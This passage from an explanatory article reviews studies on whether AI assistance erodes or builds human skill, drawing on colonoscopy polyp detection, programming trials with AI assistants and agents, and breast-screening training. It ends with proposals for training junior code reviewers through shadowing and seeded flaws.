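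The study was not randomised, so other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

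| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or lasting gain in either group from the first phase to the last.

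The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before it in Poland (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 times in Norway (0.76 to 1.12). Both confidence intervals include a fall of about 11% to 24% in the odds. The Norwegian result for beginners is also uncertain, because three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

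AI might even help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had first trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

### Learning to code with AI

Evidence from programming is more about how people acquire skill than how they lose it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial from Anthropic, 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

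Anthropic reports that participants with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to finding flaws. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

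The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
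| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as those who worked without AI. But they chose their own approach, so they may have been keener to learn or better programmers from the start. The groups were also very small, and the quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it did not measure lasting skill.

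*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and those without it scored 69%, but the AI group remembered less of the content. The gap in recall was the same when the students were tested again after 48 hours, so the AI group had learned less at the start and did not forget faster.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Beginners with the agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less, so a manager who looked only at the code could not have told them apart.

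This finding applies only partly to reviewers. Many of the questions tested whether students remembered their code, whereas a reviewer has the code on the screen. The agent's users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type that asked how the website would change if someone altered a given piece of code. That type is probably the closest to what a reviewer does.

Two other studies suggest that people's own effort matters more than how often they use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who worked harder on their own improved more. How often they asked AI for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for that effort and for initial ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed more signs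 of AI use improved more slowly, except among contestants linked to elite competitions. The researchers inferred AI use from these records, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

### Where the next expert reviewers come from

Junior developers have traditionally learned by fixing small bugs, breaking things and reading senior colleagues' objections. AI agents now do many of those tasks. A company saves money by giving them to agents, but in ten years it may lack people who know how its billing system fails.

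Breast screening in Australia offers a model for training reviewers before they work alone. *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* describes a rule requiring new readers to complete 2,000 "shadow" readings before they report mammograms independently. Radiologists also receive biopsy results every month and a report every three months on the cancers they found and missed. Those interviewed valued this feedback, though interviews cannot show how much it improved their detection.

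A junior developer could similarly review the same changes as a senior developer and record their findings before seeing the senior's. The team would then send every later bug report about a change to everyone who approved it. Shadowing alone provides few examples of rare problems. If 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, 2,000 readings include only about 16 to 30 cancers. Adding seeded flaws would give junior reviewers more examples in less time.

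Other proposals change how people work with agents. *Agents That Teach* (2026) suggests designing agents to restore the learning that developers used to pick up while searching for an answer, comparing possible fixes and writing one they could justify. A simpler approach, based on Shen and Tamkin's results, is that junior developers could debug some failures themselves before asking an agent, and question the agent about its code before submitting it. Nobody in that trial was assigned to work this way, so the effect on learning is still a guess.

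AI may also widen what developers learn. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills (Choudhuri, 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*). But these are self-reports, and finishing unfamiliar work with AI doesn't show that developers can judge it.

Companies will find it hard to tell from the data they already collect whether their reviewers are gaining or losing skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover a large amount of work but do not show whether people are becoming more capable, while controlled experiments measure capability only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. A team that plants flaws for training could collect some of the missing data by having its junior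 reviewers look for a few of them without AI every three months.
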